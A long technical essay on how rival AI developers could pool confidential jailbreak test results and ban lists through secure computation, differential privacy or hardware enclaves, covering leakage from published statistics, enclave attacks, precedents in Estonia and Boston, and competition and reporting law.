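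In 2020, researchers factored an 829-bit RSA challenge number, which has the same form as a Paillier key. Security standards now reject 1,024-bit keys as too weak, but these were still common around 2011, when Sato and colleagues published their protocol. Developers who reuse old code should therefore check the key length.

Breaking a 2,048-bit key would take roughly 200 billion times as much work as factoring the 829-bit number, by the standard estimate for the best published factoring method. More hardware alone will not make this feasible soon, but a better method could.

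A large enough quantum computer would break Paillier's scheme. It would also break the hashed matching described earlier for accounts, even though that matching does not depend on factoring. Developers cannot simply replace Paillier's scheme with one of the newer US post-quantum standards, because those cover key exchange and digital signatures, not arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The closest substitutes are homomorphic schemes based on lattices, such as those in OpenFHE. They rely on mathematical problems similar to those behind the main post-quantum standard for key exchange, and no known quantum algorithm breaks them.

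How much this matters depends on how long the data stay sensitive. A list of prompts that broke a model becomes much less useful to attackers once the developer retires the model, though weaknesses can persist in a successor built from the same pretraining run. Ban lists name real people, and exposing the lists could harm them decades later. For either kind of data, A should create a new key for every computation, so that breaking one key exposes only one column.

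With secret sharing, no amount of computing power, now or in the future, can recover A's results from the masked entries alone, provided the masks are truly random and never reused. Most software instead generates masks from a short seed, so security again depends on an assumption about what attackers can compute.

The delivery of the masks is also a weak point. B already has A's masked column, so if it records the message in which the helper sent A the masks and later breaks the connection's encryption, it can subtract the masks and read A's results. The helper and A can protect the connection with post-quantum encryption. They could also avoid the network, since the masks for 1,000 prompts take up about two kilobytes and a courier could deliver enough for years of computations on one memory stick.

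## What the published results reveal

Even if the messages developers exchange during the computation leak nothing, each developer can combine the published result with what it already knows. When only a few developers take part, that can be enough to work out another developer's confidential results.

### Subtracting known results

If A and B publish their average rate, 5.0%, A can double it and subtract its own 4% to get B's 6%, and B can work out A's rate the same way. With three developers, two have to collude to learn the third's rate, as with the secure sum. B and C can subtract their own rates from three times the average to get A's 4%.

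B alone learns less. It knows that A and C have 90 breaks between them, so A could have anywhere from 0 to 90. If the developers also publish the exact standard error, B can calculate the sum of the overlap counts, 75, which narrows A's total to between 8 and 82. Outside knowledge narrows the range much further. For example, if B knows from a public test that C's rate is about 5%, it can estimate A's at about 4%.

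Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, measured this leak for average salaries. Their example was a study of the gender pay gap in Boston, whose designers recommended at least five contributors. If all the inputs follow the same normal distribution, one contributor's loss of privacy, in bits, is

½ log₂( (*n* + 1) / *n* ),

where *n* is the number of other contributors who are not working with the attacker. When B tries to learn A's rate, only C is left, so the loss is half a bit, and B's uncertainty about A's rate (its standard deviation) shrinks by 29%. With five such contributors it would shrink by 9%, and with 24 by 2%. A city has enough employers for this, but there are few leading AI developers.

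Repeating the computation with different members is riskier. If a fourth developer, D, joins with 70 breaks and the others submit the same columns as before, the average rises from 5.0% to 5.5%. Anyone who compares the two averages can calculate D's 7%, even without having taken part. Baccarini and colleagues found that two runs leak least when about half the contributors change between them, which would be hard to arrange with only three or four developers. A more practical rule is to publish a new average only after every developer has tested a new model, so that subtracting the old total from the new one no longer isolates one developer's result.

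### Columns made up to extract an answer

Even an honest overlap count reveals some information about individual prompts. Of the 40 prompts that break A's model, 25 also break B's, so A knows that each of the 40 has a 63% chance of breaking B's model, compared with 3.6% for each of the other 960. If the overlap had been 40, A would know that all 40 break B's model.

If A is dishonest, it can learn B's result for any prompt it chooses. Suppose it enters a column with a single 1, for prompt 2, and the overlap count is 1. A then knows that prompt 2 breaks B's model. Testing every prompt this way would take 1,000 runs, but A can use fewer by repeatedly halving the set of prompts. It enters 1s for the first 500 prompts, gets the count for the other 500 by subtraction, and keeps splitting every group that contains breaks. This finds all 60 of B's breaks in about 260 runs.

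A can also avoid submitting columns that look suspicious. It submits its real column and gets 25, then changes the entry for prompt 1,000 from 0 to 1, resubmits the column, and gets 26. The increase shows that prompt 1,000 breaks B's model.

B can also use regression to learn whether a single prompt broke A's model. If B adds a variable that is 1 for that prompt and 0 for all the others, its coefficient will be strongly positive if the prompt broke the model and strongly negative if it did not. Choosing an input this way does not work on averages. Baccarini and colleagues prove that an attacker's input does not affect what it learns from a sum, because the attacker can always subtract that input.

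### Restricting inputs and queries

Four rules make such attacks harder:

| Rule | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed inputs: each developer commits to one column per model | Comparing runs with slightly different columns | One run with a made-up column |
| Range checks: each developer proves that its entries are all 0 or 1 | Columns such as 1, 2, 4, 8 | A column with a single 1 |
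| Minimum counts: no result if a column has fewer than, say, ten 1s | A column with a single 1 | Padding the column with prompts whose results A knows |
| Query limits: one run per quarter | Halving | Rivals pooling what each learns from its own run |

Padding is easy when B's model is public. A finds 30 prompts that break the model, enters a 1 for each of them and for the prompt it wants to know about, and checks whether the count is 30 or 31. Minimum counts also exclude the safest models. The lowest rate in Gray Swan's contest was 0.3%, which would be three breaks in 1,000. Refusing to give a result would reveal that the model had fewer than ten breaks.

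With all four rules in place, a dishonest developer could learn about only a few prompts per quarter. If B's model is public, A could get the same information more easily by trying the prompts itself, so the remaining leak matters mainly for unreleased models and ban lists.

A query limit is still needed when a little noise is added to each answer. *Subgraph Counting with Local Node Differential Privacy* (2026) restates a known result about random queries on a random column of *n* 0s and 1s. An attacker can recover 99% of the column if the number of queries is proportional to *n* and at least four-fifths of the answers have errors below the order of √*n*. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so it gives no exact safe number of queries for 1,000 prompts.

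### Attacks on a small set of exact counts

Even with a query limit, the permitted answers can still reveal confidential information. *Automated Privacy Risk Estimation of Limited Fixed Aggregate Statistics* (Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye, 2026) tests an attack called DeSIA on exact counts from US census data. Each dataset covered at least 454 people, and the attacker saw one count for every four people. The attacker also knew the target's age, sex and race, and had to work out whether the target was Hispanic. The researchers had randomised whether each target was listed as Hispanic, so the attacker could learn this only from the counts.

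The DeSIA attack first checks whether only one answer fits all the counts. If both answers fit, it simulates 20,000 similar datasets and trains a model to predict the answer from their counts. Given one person with the attribute and one without, the attack ranked them correctly 75% of the time. At a threshold that wrongly flagged one person in 1,000, it identified 14% of those with the attribute. This fell to 10% when the attacker had no similar real data to learn from. Adding noise or publishing fewer counts weakened the attack.

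The headline results for A, B and C are much less exposed. They contain only seven counts for 1,000 prompts, made up of three totals, three overlap counts and one three-way count. But breaking them down by 36 types of attack would produce 252 counts, about the same ratio of counts to records as in the census test. All the developers also know each prompt's type, the kind of background knowledge DeSIA uses. Small groups carry the most risk, because a type with four prompts and four breaks reveals all four results. The developers should therefore publish breakdowns only for large groups.

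### When the average is the secret

In health research, the confidential information is each patient's record. An average over thousands of patients reveals almost nothing about any one of them, and publishing it is usually the purpose of the study. For AI developers, the average of a developer's column is its jailbreak or misuse rate, which may be the figure it wants to keep confidential.

This matters less for public models, whose jailbreak rates outsiders can measure. But a joint computation is most useful for unreleased models and for misuse, where a developer is most likely to want its rate kept secret. A method can therefore protect every record to the standard health researchers require and still reveal the rate an AI developer most wants to hide.

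### Differential privacy for a prompt and for a developer

Differential privacy makes this problem precise. It guarantees that changing one unit of data barely changes the published result, usually by adding random noise. Formally, a method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₀ and D₁ that differ in one unit and any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(D₀) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(D₁) ∈ *S*] + δ.

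A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure, which is zero in the examples below. At ε = 1, no result can be more than 2.72 times as likely with one dataset as with the other.

The usual way to protect a count is the Laplace mechanism, described in *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (Fu and Wang, 2026). It adds noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than the normal distribution. The noise has a scale of Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one unit can change the result, and a standard deviation of √2 times that scale.

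If the unit is one prompt, Δ for an overlap count is 1. At ε = 1, the noise scale is then 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so the published overlap would typically be between 23 and 27 instead of exactly 25. This error hardly matters, because drawing a different 1,000 prompts would change the overlap by about 5. But the noise greatly weakens the attack that uses a column with a single 1. If A thinks there is a 6% chance that prompt 2 breaks B's model, no published count can raise that estimate above 15%.

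Each additional result weakens the protection. According to *SoK* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026), a review of work that combines cryptography with differential privacy, the simplest rule is to add up the ε of all the results. Ten counts at ε = 1 give a total of 10, which would allow A's estimate to rise from 6% to 99.9%. Keeping the total at 1 requires noise of about 14 in each count, more than half the overlap.

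The unit of privacy protection also has to cover everything that would reveal the secret. If B wants to hide that a technique works on its model, and the test includes ten variants of that technique, B has to protect all ten prompts together. Capano and colleagues note that protecting each record at ε protects a group of *z* records at only *z*ε. Protecting all ten prompts together at ε = 1 therefore takes ten times as much noise as protecting one prompt at that level.

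Hiding a whole developer's results requires far more noise. A developer's rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, so changing one developer's rate could move the average by up to 33 percentage points with three developers, or 20 points with five.

| Unit | Published result | Noise scale at ε = 1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | Overlap of 25 | 1 | 1.4 |
| One prompt | Average of 5.0% | 0.1 points | 0.14 points |
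| A family of ten prompts | Overlap of 25 | 10 | 14 |
| One developer of three | Average of 5.0% | 33 points | 47 points |
| One developer of five | Average of 5.0% | 20 points | 28 points |

Noise with a scale of 33 points makes a 5% average useless. The developers could agree to count any rate above 10% as 10%, which would cut the scale to 3.3 points for three developers and 2 points for five. That is still too much noise, and the cap would understate the average whenever a model's rate exceeded 10%. Raising ε to 10 would also reduce the scale to 3.3 points, but a result could then be 22,000 times as likely under one dataset as under the other, which is hardly any protection.

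Whatever method is used, if the published average of three developers is accurate to within 1 point, B and C can together calculate A's rate to within 3 points, so they would know that it was between 1% and 7%. Publishing only whether the average is below 6% reveals less, but B and C would still learn that A's rate is below 7%. With so few developers, any average that is useful to the public will also reveal something about each developer.

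A published result can be labeled "differentially private" and still reveal a developer's overall break rate. *Differentially Private Vertical Federated Learning Primitives*, by Cohen-Addad, Kacham and colleagues, defines the guarantee for a vertical partition in terms of a change to one user's data at one party. For prompts, that is a change to one entry in one column. Under that definition, A could publish its count of 40 breaks with noise of 1.4, and everyone would learn its 4% rate to within a few tenths of a percentage point.

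For ban lists, adding noise to protect one person is worthwhile in itself and barely affects accuracy, since noise of 1.4 is negligible in a count of thousands. But it does nothing to hide the developer's misuse rate.

### The limit for two parties

Even protecting single prompts is difficult if A and B have neither a trusted helper nor encryption. Each sees everything the other sends, so the messages themselves have to be differentially private. *The Limits of Two-Party Differential Privacy* (McGregor, Mironov and colleagues, 2011, a corrected version of a 2010 conference paper) shows that an overlap count over *n* prompts must then have an error on the order of √*n*, up to a logarithmic factor. For 1,000 prompts, √*n* is about 32, which is larger than the overlap of 25.

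The proof relies on the fact that if the messages protect every entry, each entry in A's column remains partly unpredictable to B even after B has seen all the messages, and the same is true of B's column for A. McGregor and colleagues show that multiplying two such columns row by row and adding the products gives a total spread over a range of roughly √*n*, so neither party can estimate the total more closely than that.

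A simple old method called randomised response nearly reaches this limit. At ε = 1, each developer flips each entry with 27% probability, so A's column would contain about 287 apparent breaks instead of 40. In the version by Cohen-Addad and colleagues, the developers send their noisy columns to a coordinator, which corrects for the flips by replacing each 1 with 1.58 and each 0 with −0.58. It then multiplies the columns row by row and adds up the products. The result is right on average, but for A and B its typical error is about 31.

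The limit applies to columns in which 0s and 1s are about equally common, and a more accurate result is possible when failures are rare. Suppose only A flips its entries and sends them to B. B adds up the corrected values for the 60 prompts that broke its own model, adds a little noise to protect its own column, and announces the total. The typical error is then about 8, which is a quarter of 32 but still nearly a third of the overlap.

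Secure computation avoids the limit because the developers never exchange noisy columns. They compute the overlap in secret-shared or encrypted form, add noise before anyone sees the count, and reveal only the noisy count. The error can then be as low as 1.4, the same as from the noise a trusted outsider would need to add.

The guarantee holds only against parties without the computing power to break the cryptography. *On the Complexity of Two-Party Differential Privacy* (Haitner, Mazor and colleagues, 2021) explains that the standard construction relies on oblivious transfer, in which one party receives one of two messages and the sender does not learn which. The paper also proves that any two-party protocol that clearly beats the limit could be used to agree on a secret key over a public channel. The developers therefore need some form of public-key cryptography unless they use a helper,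 as in the masked inner product.

Quantum communication may offer another way around the limit, which still applies to developers using ordinary computers. *Quantum Advantage for Two-Party Differential Privacy* (Alabi and Khabiboulline, 2026) gives a protocol that estimates the number of prompts on which two columns differ, which is 50 for A and B. At ε = 1, its average error is about 1.7 however many prompts there are, and it needs no assumption about computing power. But each party has to forward the quantum messages exactly as prescribed. A party that measures the first message and then quits can learn about the other's column.

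### Who draws the noise

The simplest approach is for each developer to add its own noise. After a secret-shared inner product, A and B each hold one part of the overlap, and each adds noise to its part before revealing it. A can subtract its own noise from the published count, so B's noise alone must protect B's column. Each must therefore add the full amount, which raises the total noise from 1.4 to 2.0. With three developers, any two of whom might collude, the total would be 2.4. If B adds too little noise, B mainly weakens the protection of its own column.

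Capano and colleagues warn that this approach ruins accuracy when there are many parties and nearly all of them might collude. For two or three AI developers, the extra noise is small, so the simplest approach is a good one.

The alternative is to draw the noise inside the secure computation, so that nobody knows it and 1.4 is enough. Fu and Wang found a serious flaw in six published designs that do this. These designs draw noise of a standard size and then multiply it by the scale they need. Suppose the computer stores numbers in steps of 0.01 and multiplies the noise by 3. The noise can then only be a multiple of 0.03. If the published overlap is 25.36, the true count could be 25, which would require noise of 0.36, but not 26, since -0.64 isn't a multiple of 0.03. In tests on two of the designs with a multiplier of 2 or more, Fu and Wang could almost always tell which of two datasets had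 produced the results.

The repaired version builds the noise from secret coin flips, so the noise can take any value the computer can store. It is up to 1,300 times faster than the flawed approach, which needed about 19 seconds to draw a single Laplace value over a simulated long-distance connection. Developers who publish only counts can avoid the flaw by using whole-number noise.

Other recent protocols combine secure computation and noise for broader tasks. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (Jin, Rachuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for training prediction models on vertically split data. The parties divide their information among three servers run by separate organisations, and the servers add noise before releasing the model. The protocol assumes that all parties are honest but curious and that at most one server is compromised. It does not provide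 confidence intervals or hypothesis tests, so it would not replace the methods for overlap counts.

*Differentially Private Secure Multiplication* (2026) is closer to the problem of counting prompts that break all three models. The standard method needs four separately controlled computers to multiply three private numbers exactly in a single round while protecting against one curious party. A, B and C would have only three. The new protocol needs fewer computers, but its product is less accurate and it leaks a small amount of information, which differential privacy bounds. The standard method also works with three computers if they exchange several rounds of messages. The developers need this count only a few times a year, so the extra rounds are worth accepting for an exact product, to which they can then add as much noise as they choose.

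## Who would run the computation and under which rules

A, B and C could run these computations among themselves, hand their columns to a neutral body, or upload them to an enclave that runs code they have all approved. The arrangements differ in whom A has to trust and in what the developers can find out:

| Arrangement | Whom or what A must trust | What leaks if that trust fails | Possible analyses |
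|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol among the developers | The encryption, or a helper that does not collude | A's column | Overlap counts, tests and some regressions |
| Neutral body | Its staff and its security | Every developer's column | Anything, including questions that come up later |
| Enclave | The chip maker, the people with physical access to the machine, and the reviewers of the code | Every developer's column | Anything the approved code can do |

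Using the neutral body is the simplest arrangement, and the only one in which somebody looks at the data. With all three columns in one file, its statisticians can run the pooled analysis, fit generalised linear mixed models, sort the file for odd entries, and ask B for the log behind a suspicious 0. Three columns of 1,000 digits would fit on one printed page, so a statistician could analyse them on a laptop with no network connection and wipe it the same day.

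While the file exists, a single theft or subpoena would expose every developer's results. The developers also have to find a body that they all trust and that will take the job. A government institute might pass the results to an enforcement agency, and an industry body depends on its members.

The developers can run a protocol among themselves without creating a combined file, and this is enough for a few overlap counts. But each developer has to install and maintain the software, and nobody can look through the combined data for mistakes.

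The developers could also divide the neutral body's job among several hosts. Each developer would secret-share its column among the hosts, which would run the computation. The columns would stay private unless hosts colluded, and the developers would have nothing to do after uploading their shares. Estonian government agencies have used this arrangement on real data, as described below.

### How an enclave works

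Before uploading its column, A needs evidence that the machine is genuine, that its owner cannot look inside, and that it is running the right program. *Double Blind Evals* explains how enclaves provide this. Applied to A, B and C, the steps would be:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature comes from a genuine chip.
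2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The machine's owner sees only the encrypted version.
3. The system hashes each layer of software as it loads, and the chip signs the hashes. The result is called an attestation report.
4. A, B and C each rebuild the software from its source code and compare the hashes. They also send a random number that the report has to include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
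5. If everything matches, they upload their columns over an encrypted connection. The enclave runs the code, returns the agreed results and shuts down.

*Double Blind Evals* illustrates the idea with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their bank balances. Counting the prompts that break both A's and B's models is the same kind of task.

### Enclave tests with AI developers

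The non-profit OpenMined makes PySyft, software that lets two organisations submit, review and approve code for an enclave. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's own models, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential questions. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on the computation and approving it.

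The first test with real secrets came in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that outside testers evaluated Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights (the numbers that define the model) or showing Google their prompts. AVERI, an AI auditing non-profit, ran reserved MLCommons prompts that no model had processed before, and its staff judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own prompts on content that is harmful in Singapore's context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes this as the milestone that the 2024 pilot had missed.

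The technical report, *Double Blind Evals*, acknowledges several gaps. Google's model relied on proprietary code that AVERI could not fully inspect, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders cannot rebuild the individual versions of the enclave's operating system to check their hashes. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI wanted to keep its prompts from Google, but Google supplied the model, the cloud and the verification, so the test still depended a good deal on Google's honesty.

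Rival developers would probably not accept those terms for their own results. Another host would be hard to find because the largest cloud companies have a stake in which developers succeed. Google develops its own models, Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI.

In other respects, pooling results would be easier than testing a model. A program that counts overlaps is short and contains no trade secrets, so every developer could read all of it. It also needs no graphics chips, so the separate attestation system for those chips would be unnecessary. *Double Blind Evals* names legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. An overlap count would need less code review, but the legal work might grow because the parties would be competitors.

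Both tests protected one model and one tester's questions from each other, and neither pooled results from rival developers. The same is true of most current research. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the US government's AI standards centre agreed in March 2026 to do joint research with OpenMined on evaluations in which the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential. This could include pooled results, but the announcement does not mention them. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes enclaves in which testers could study a model's internal computations, with three layouts that distribute trust differently. It describes the hardware as ready for production, but the measuring tools are still only a design.

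Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, say a mutual privacy problem exists when each side needs information that the other wants to keep secret. An outside tester may need a model's weights or training details. Rivals who want an overlap count need much less from each other, since neither has any use for a single entry in the other's column. But each needs to know that the other tested the model it actually sells. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer could submit one version for testing and deploy another. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary ID, which identifies the model without describing it. Developers could attach such an ID to every column they submit.

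### Attacks on enclaves

Recent attacks show that someone with access to the machine can sometimes break an enclave's guarantees alone, although *Double Blind Evals* argues that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to do so.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack on Intel TDX, the technology that encrypted the main memory in the Gemini test. TDX encrypts memory but does not check that the data it reads back are the latest version. The attack uses a device, built from parts that cost $159, that sits on the connection to the memory and discards selected writes, so the processor keeps using old data that the attacker has prepared.

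The researchers used this in two attacks. In the first, they switched someone else's protected machine into a debugging mode that lets the host read its memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. In the second, a machine running the attacker's software produces a valid attestation report for different software. A stronger memory setting prevents the first attack but not the second, so a dishonest host could still show A, B and C the correct hashes, receive all three columns and read them.

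An attacker needs only one brief visit to install the device and can do everything else remotely. De Meulemeester and colleagues list data-centre technicians, tampering during delivery, and access compelled by the authorities as possible routes. The last route matters for developers who choose an enclave to keep their results from investigators.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used second-hand equipment costing less than $1,000 to watch the traffic between processor and memory. The chips always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, which allowed the researchers to recover an Intel attestation key from the traffic and sign reports for any computer. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running programs with no protection. Intel has indicated that no update can fix the memory encryption in its current chips. Both Intel and AMD regard physical attacks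 as outside what their products are meant to prevent, so customers still have to trust their cloud provider, which enclaves were supposed to make unnecessary.

Some attacks don't need physical access. *Mior* (2026) uses software alone to break SEV-SNP, the AMD technology used in the 2024 pilot. The attack lets a malicious host read and change the protected memory or forge attestation reports. *SKYFALL* recovers data that AMD processors leave in their cache, partly by exploiting gaps in AMD's fixes for earlier attacks.

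The connection to the enclave can also be insecure. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that a client can verify a genuine enclave and still send its data to a different, compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

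An enclave therefore protects reasonably well against a rival with no access to the machine, but only weakly against the host. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that the machine is in a secure data centre, or accepting only specific processors known to be in one. Developers could also combine enclaves with secret sharing. Each developer would split its column into random shares and send them to three enclaves, run by different companies on different makes of chip. An attacker who broke into one enclave would see only random digits, and columns of 1,000 entries would need very little extra computing.

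### Precedents outside AI

Organisations in other fields have pooled secrets by secure computation. Three projects are the most relevant here:

| Project | What it computed | Who supplied data | Partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, 2015 | Whether working while studying goes with failing to graduate on time | 2 government bodies | Vertical |
| Boston, since 2016 | Pay gaps by sex and race | 69 employers in 2016, 134 in 2021 | Horizontal |
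| MIT, 2020 | Use of 171 security measures, and losses from 49 security incidents | 6 companies | Horizontal |

The Estonian study is the closest match for the method. *Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes how the study linked more than 600,000 education records from one ministry with over ten million tax payments from the tax board. Privacy and tax secrecy laws meant that neither body could simply hand over its data, so the two bodies secret-shared their records among three hosts. Two were government IT organisations and the third was Cybernetica, the company that developed the software. The statisticians analysed the records through Rmind, the tool mentioned earlier, which showed them only aggregate results and enforced the agreed study plan.

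The hosts joined the two sets of records under secure computation, but the students were selected outside it. The education ministry sent the students' ID numbers directly to the tax board, which avoided processing the tax payments of everyone in the country. This did little harm between two government bodies. But if A did the same with its ban list, B would receive the names of everyone A had banned, so AI developers would have to keep this step private too.

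Preparing the records took more time than any other part of the analysis. The data owners wanted to do as little of this as possible, so the researchers had to do it under secure computation. Estonia's data protection authority approved the system after a lengthy review, concluding that the system went beyond what the law required. The tax board helped audit the code, and contracts bound the data owners, the hosts and the statisticians. AI developers could start with cleaner data, since a column of 0s and 1s needs almost no preparation, but they should expect similar reviews.

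The effort improved the results as well as the privacy. Under the tax board's usual rules, statisticians receive incomes only for groups of at least three similar people. When the researchers repeated the study under those rules, they lost 10% to 30% of the sample, depending on the group. Anspal, Kaska and Seppo (2017), in *Using k-anonymization for registry data*, found that the two methods gave substantially different estimates of how many students had jobs. The same rule would harm safety results, because the most serious failures are usually the rarest and so the most likely to be left out.

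The Boston study is closer to the AI developers' commercial position. Employers had promised to supply pay data but worried about the legal and commercial risks. Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues (2024), in *PETs in Practice*, report that the outside bodies asked to hold the data also feared lawsuits. Boston University then offered secure computation as a way around the deadlock. AI developers looking for a neutral body might meet the same refusals, since whoever held their failure logs could also be subpoenaed.

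The Boston system took two years to get into use. The computation was simple, and most of the work was explaining it to employers and making it run in a web browser with ordinary spreadsheets. Approval and persuasion took longer than the computation, as they did for the health networks on PopMedNet. Employers now get about two weeks to submit their figures and can correct mistakes during that time, but nobody can add a new question once a session has begun.

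The university and the council that runs the study could read an employer's data if they colluded. Employers accept this risk because both organisations would put their reputations at stake and face legal liability. Himmelsbach and colleagues consider the protocol's simplicity a major reason for its success, even though it assumes honest-but-curious parties. Participation has grown, and the Boston Women's Workforce Council's *Gender and Racial Wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers* counts 156,000 employees in the 2021 data.

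Each Boston employer also learns its own rank, but not anyone else's. That works well with 134 employers, but if developer A learned that it ranked second of three, it would know that one rival was safer and one less safe, and it might be able to work out which from public test results.

The MIT project is the closest in subject matter because companies pooled information about their own security failures. Its six participants learned which missing safeguards had contributed to the largest losses without disclosing individual incidents. None of these projects involved a few direct rivals pooling results that could get a product suspended, so they provide better evidence about whether the technology works than about whether AI developers would agree to use it.

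### Competition law

Competition law limits what rivals may tell each other, whatever technology they use. In the US, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and coordinated behaviour that restrict competition. Exchanging information can break either rule if it helps rivals predict one another's plans or avoid competing.

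The usual concern is that competitors will share information about prices and output. Jailbreak rates are less obviously sensitive, but customers care how safe a model is, and rivals would learn from an unreleased model's results that a launch may be near. Secure computation keeps developer A's column from reaching developer B, but this doesn't help if the published result reveals the same information. For example, if the result is an average of two rates, each developer can use its own rate to calculate the other's.

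Old US guidance on surveys of prices and costs in health care, which lawyers also applied more widely, indicates what the authorities once considered safe. It protected a survey if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each statistic combined at least five providers, none of which contributed more than 25%. The authorities withdrew the guidance in 2023, so meeting these conditions no longer guarantees protection. The average of A, B and C would fail them anyway, because it combines only three developers and each contributes a third, but an average of five equally weighted developers would pass.

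Side agreements between the developers may be a bigger legal risk than the statistics they compute together. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had colluded to avoid competing on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers would be doing the equivalent if they reached an understanding that a 5% jailbreak rate is good enough. A contract for joint statistics should therefore specify the prompts, the code and the outputs, and leave out safety targets, launch dates and prices. Publishing the results to everyone at the same time would probably also reduce the risk, since customers and smaller competitors would learn as much as the participants.

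### Reporting duties and voluntary sharing

Developers already have to report some safety information to the authorities. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. SB 53, a California law passed in 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. These duties apply to events such as deaths, major damage or a loss of control over a model. Forty successful attacks in a laboratory test would not normally count, so incident reports cannot replace the developers' columns. The AI Office can also request documents, including test results, to check whether a developer is complying with the Act.

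Members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange details of threats and vulnerabilities with each other. For a single dangerous jailbreak, these details are more useful than a statistic, because B has to know how the technique works to block it. B can learn from an overlap count of 25 that its model shares weaknesses with A's, but not which of its 60 breaks are shared. Joint statistics are better for finding out how common shared weaknesses are and whether they are becoming rarer.

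The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9, 2026 encourages more sharing of both kinds. The version in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies and remains open to new signatories. Neither list includes Google or Meta.

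The declaration's signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber and AI control incidents, including between AI companies, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They do not promise to share any such information. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power.

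The signatories make a firmer promise about test results. They agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository for them. A standard format could settle some of the disagreements over what counts as a break. But developers will surely treat the list of prompts that broke their models as sensitive, so the repository would hold overall break rates but not the results for each prompt. Overlap counts computed in private would be a natural addition.

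### Disclosure or a regulator's access instead

Much of this protocol would be unnecessary if a regulator could order A, B and C to hand over their columns. The regulator could count the overlaps in a spreadsheet. It could also check the entries against the developers' logs, which no secure protocol can do, and publish each developer's rate. A joint average hides which model is weakest, which customers might reasonably want to know. Developers who design their own private computation also decide what the public learns, and a developer with poor results can decline to take part.

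This argument is strong for public models. Outsiders can already run the same prompts on all of them, and a published table of results would cost less than a secure protocol and be easier to check.

The case for giving records to a regulator is weaker for unreleased models and ban lists. A regulator can use the records for purposes other than statistics, and the suspension of Claude Fable 5 followed a jailbreak report to the US government. A developer that expects the authorities to see every failure has a reason to test less or record less. A government file of prompts that break every leading model would also be a valuable target for thieves. Ban lists contain the names of people in many countries, and a developer may not be allowed to send them to a foreign regulator.

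Mandatory reporting can also use secure computation. Massachusetts requires employers to report pay data, and Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts* describes a secure computation system they can use to do so. Researchers and officials see only the combined figures.

A similar law for AI could require each developer to commit to its column and send random parts of it to several independent hosts, which would compute the agreed statistics. Developers with bad results could not drop out, and nobody would hold the complete file. The regulator could deter false reports by checking a random sample of entries against the developers' logs. It would see some failures in the sample, but far fewer than if it collected every column.
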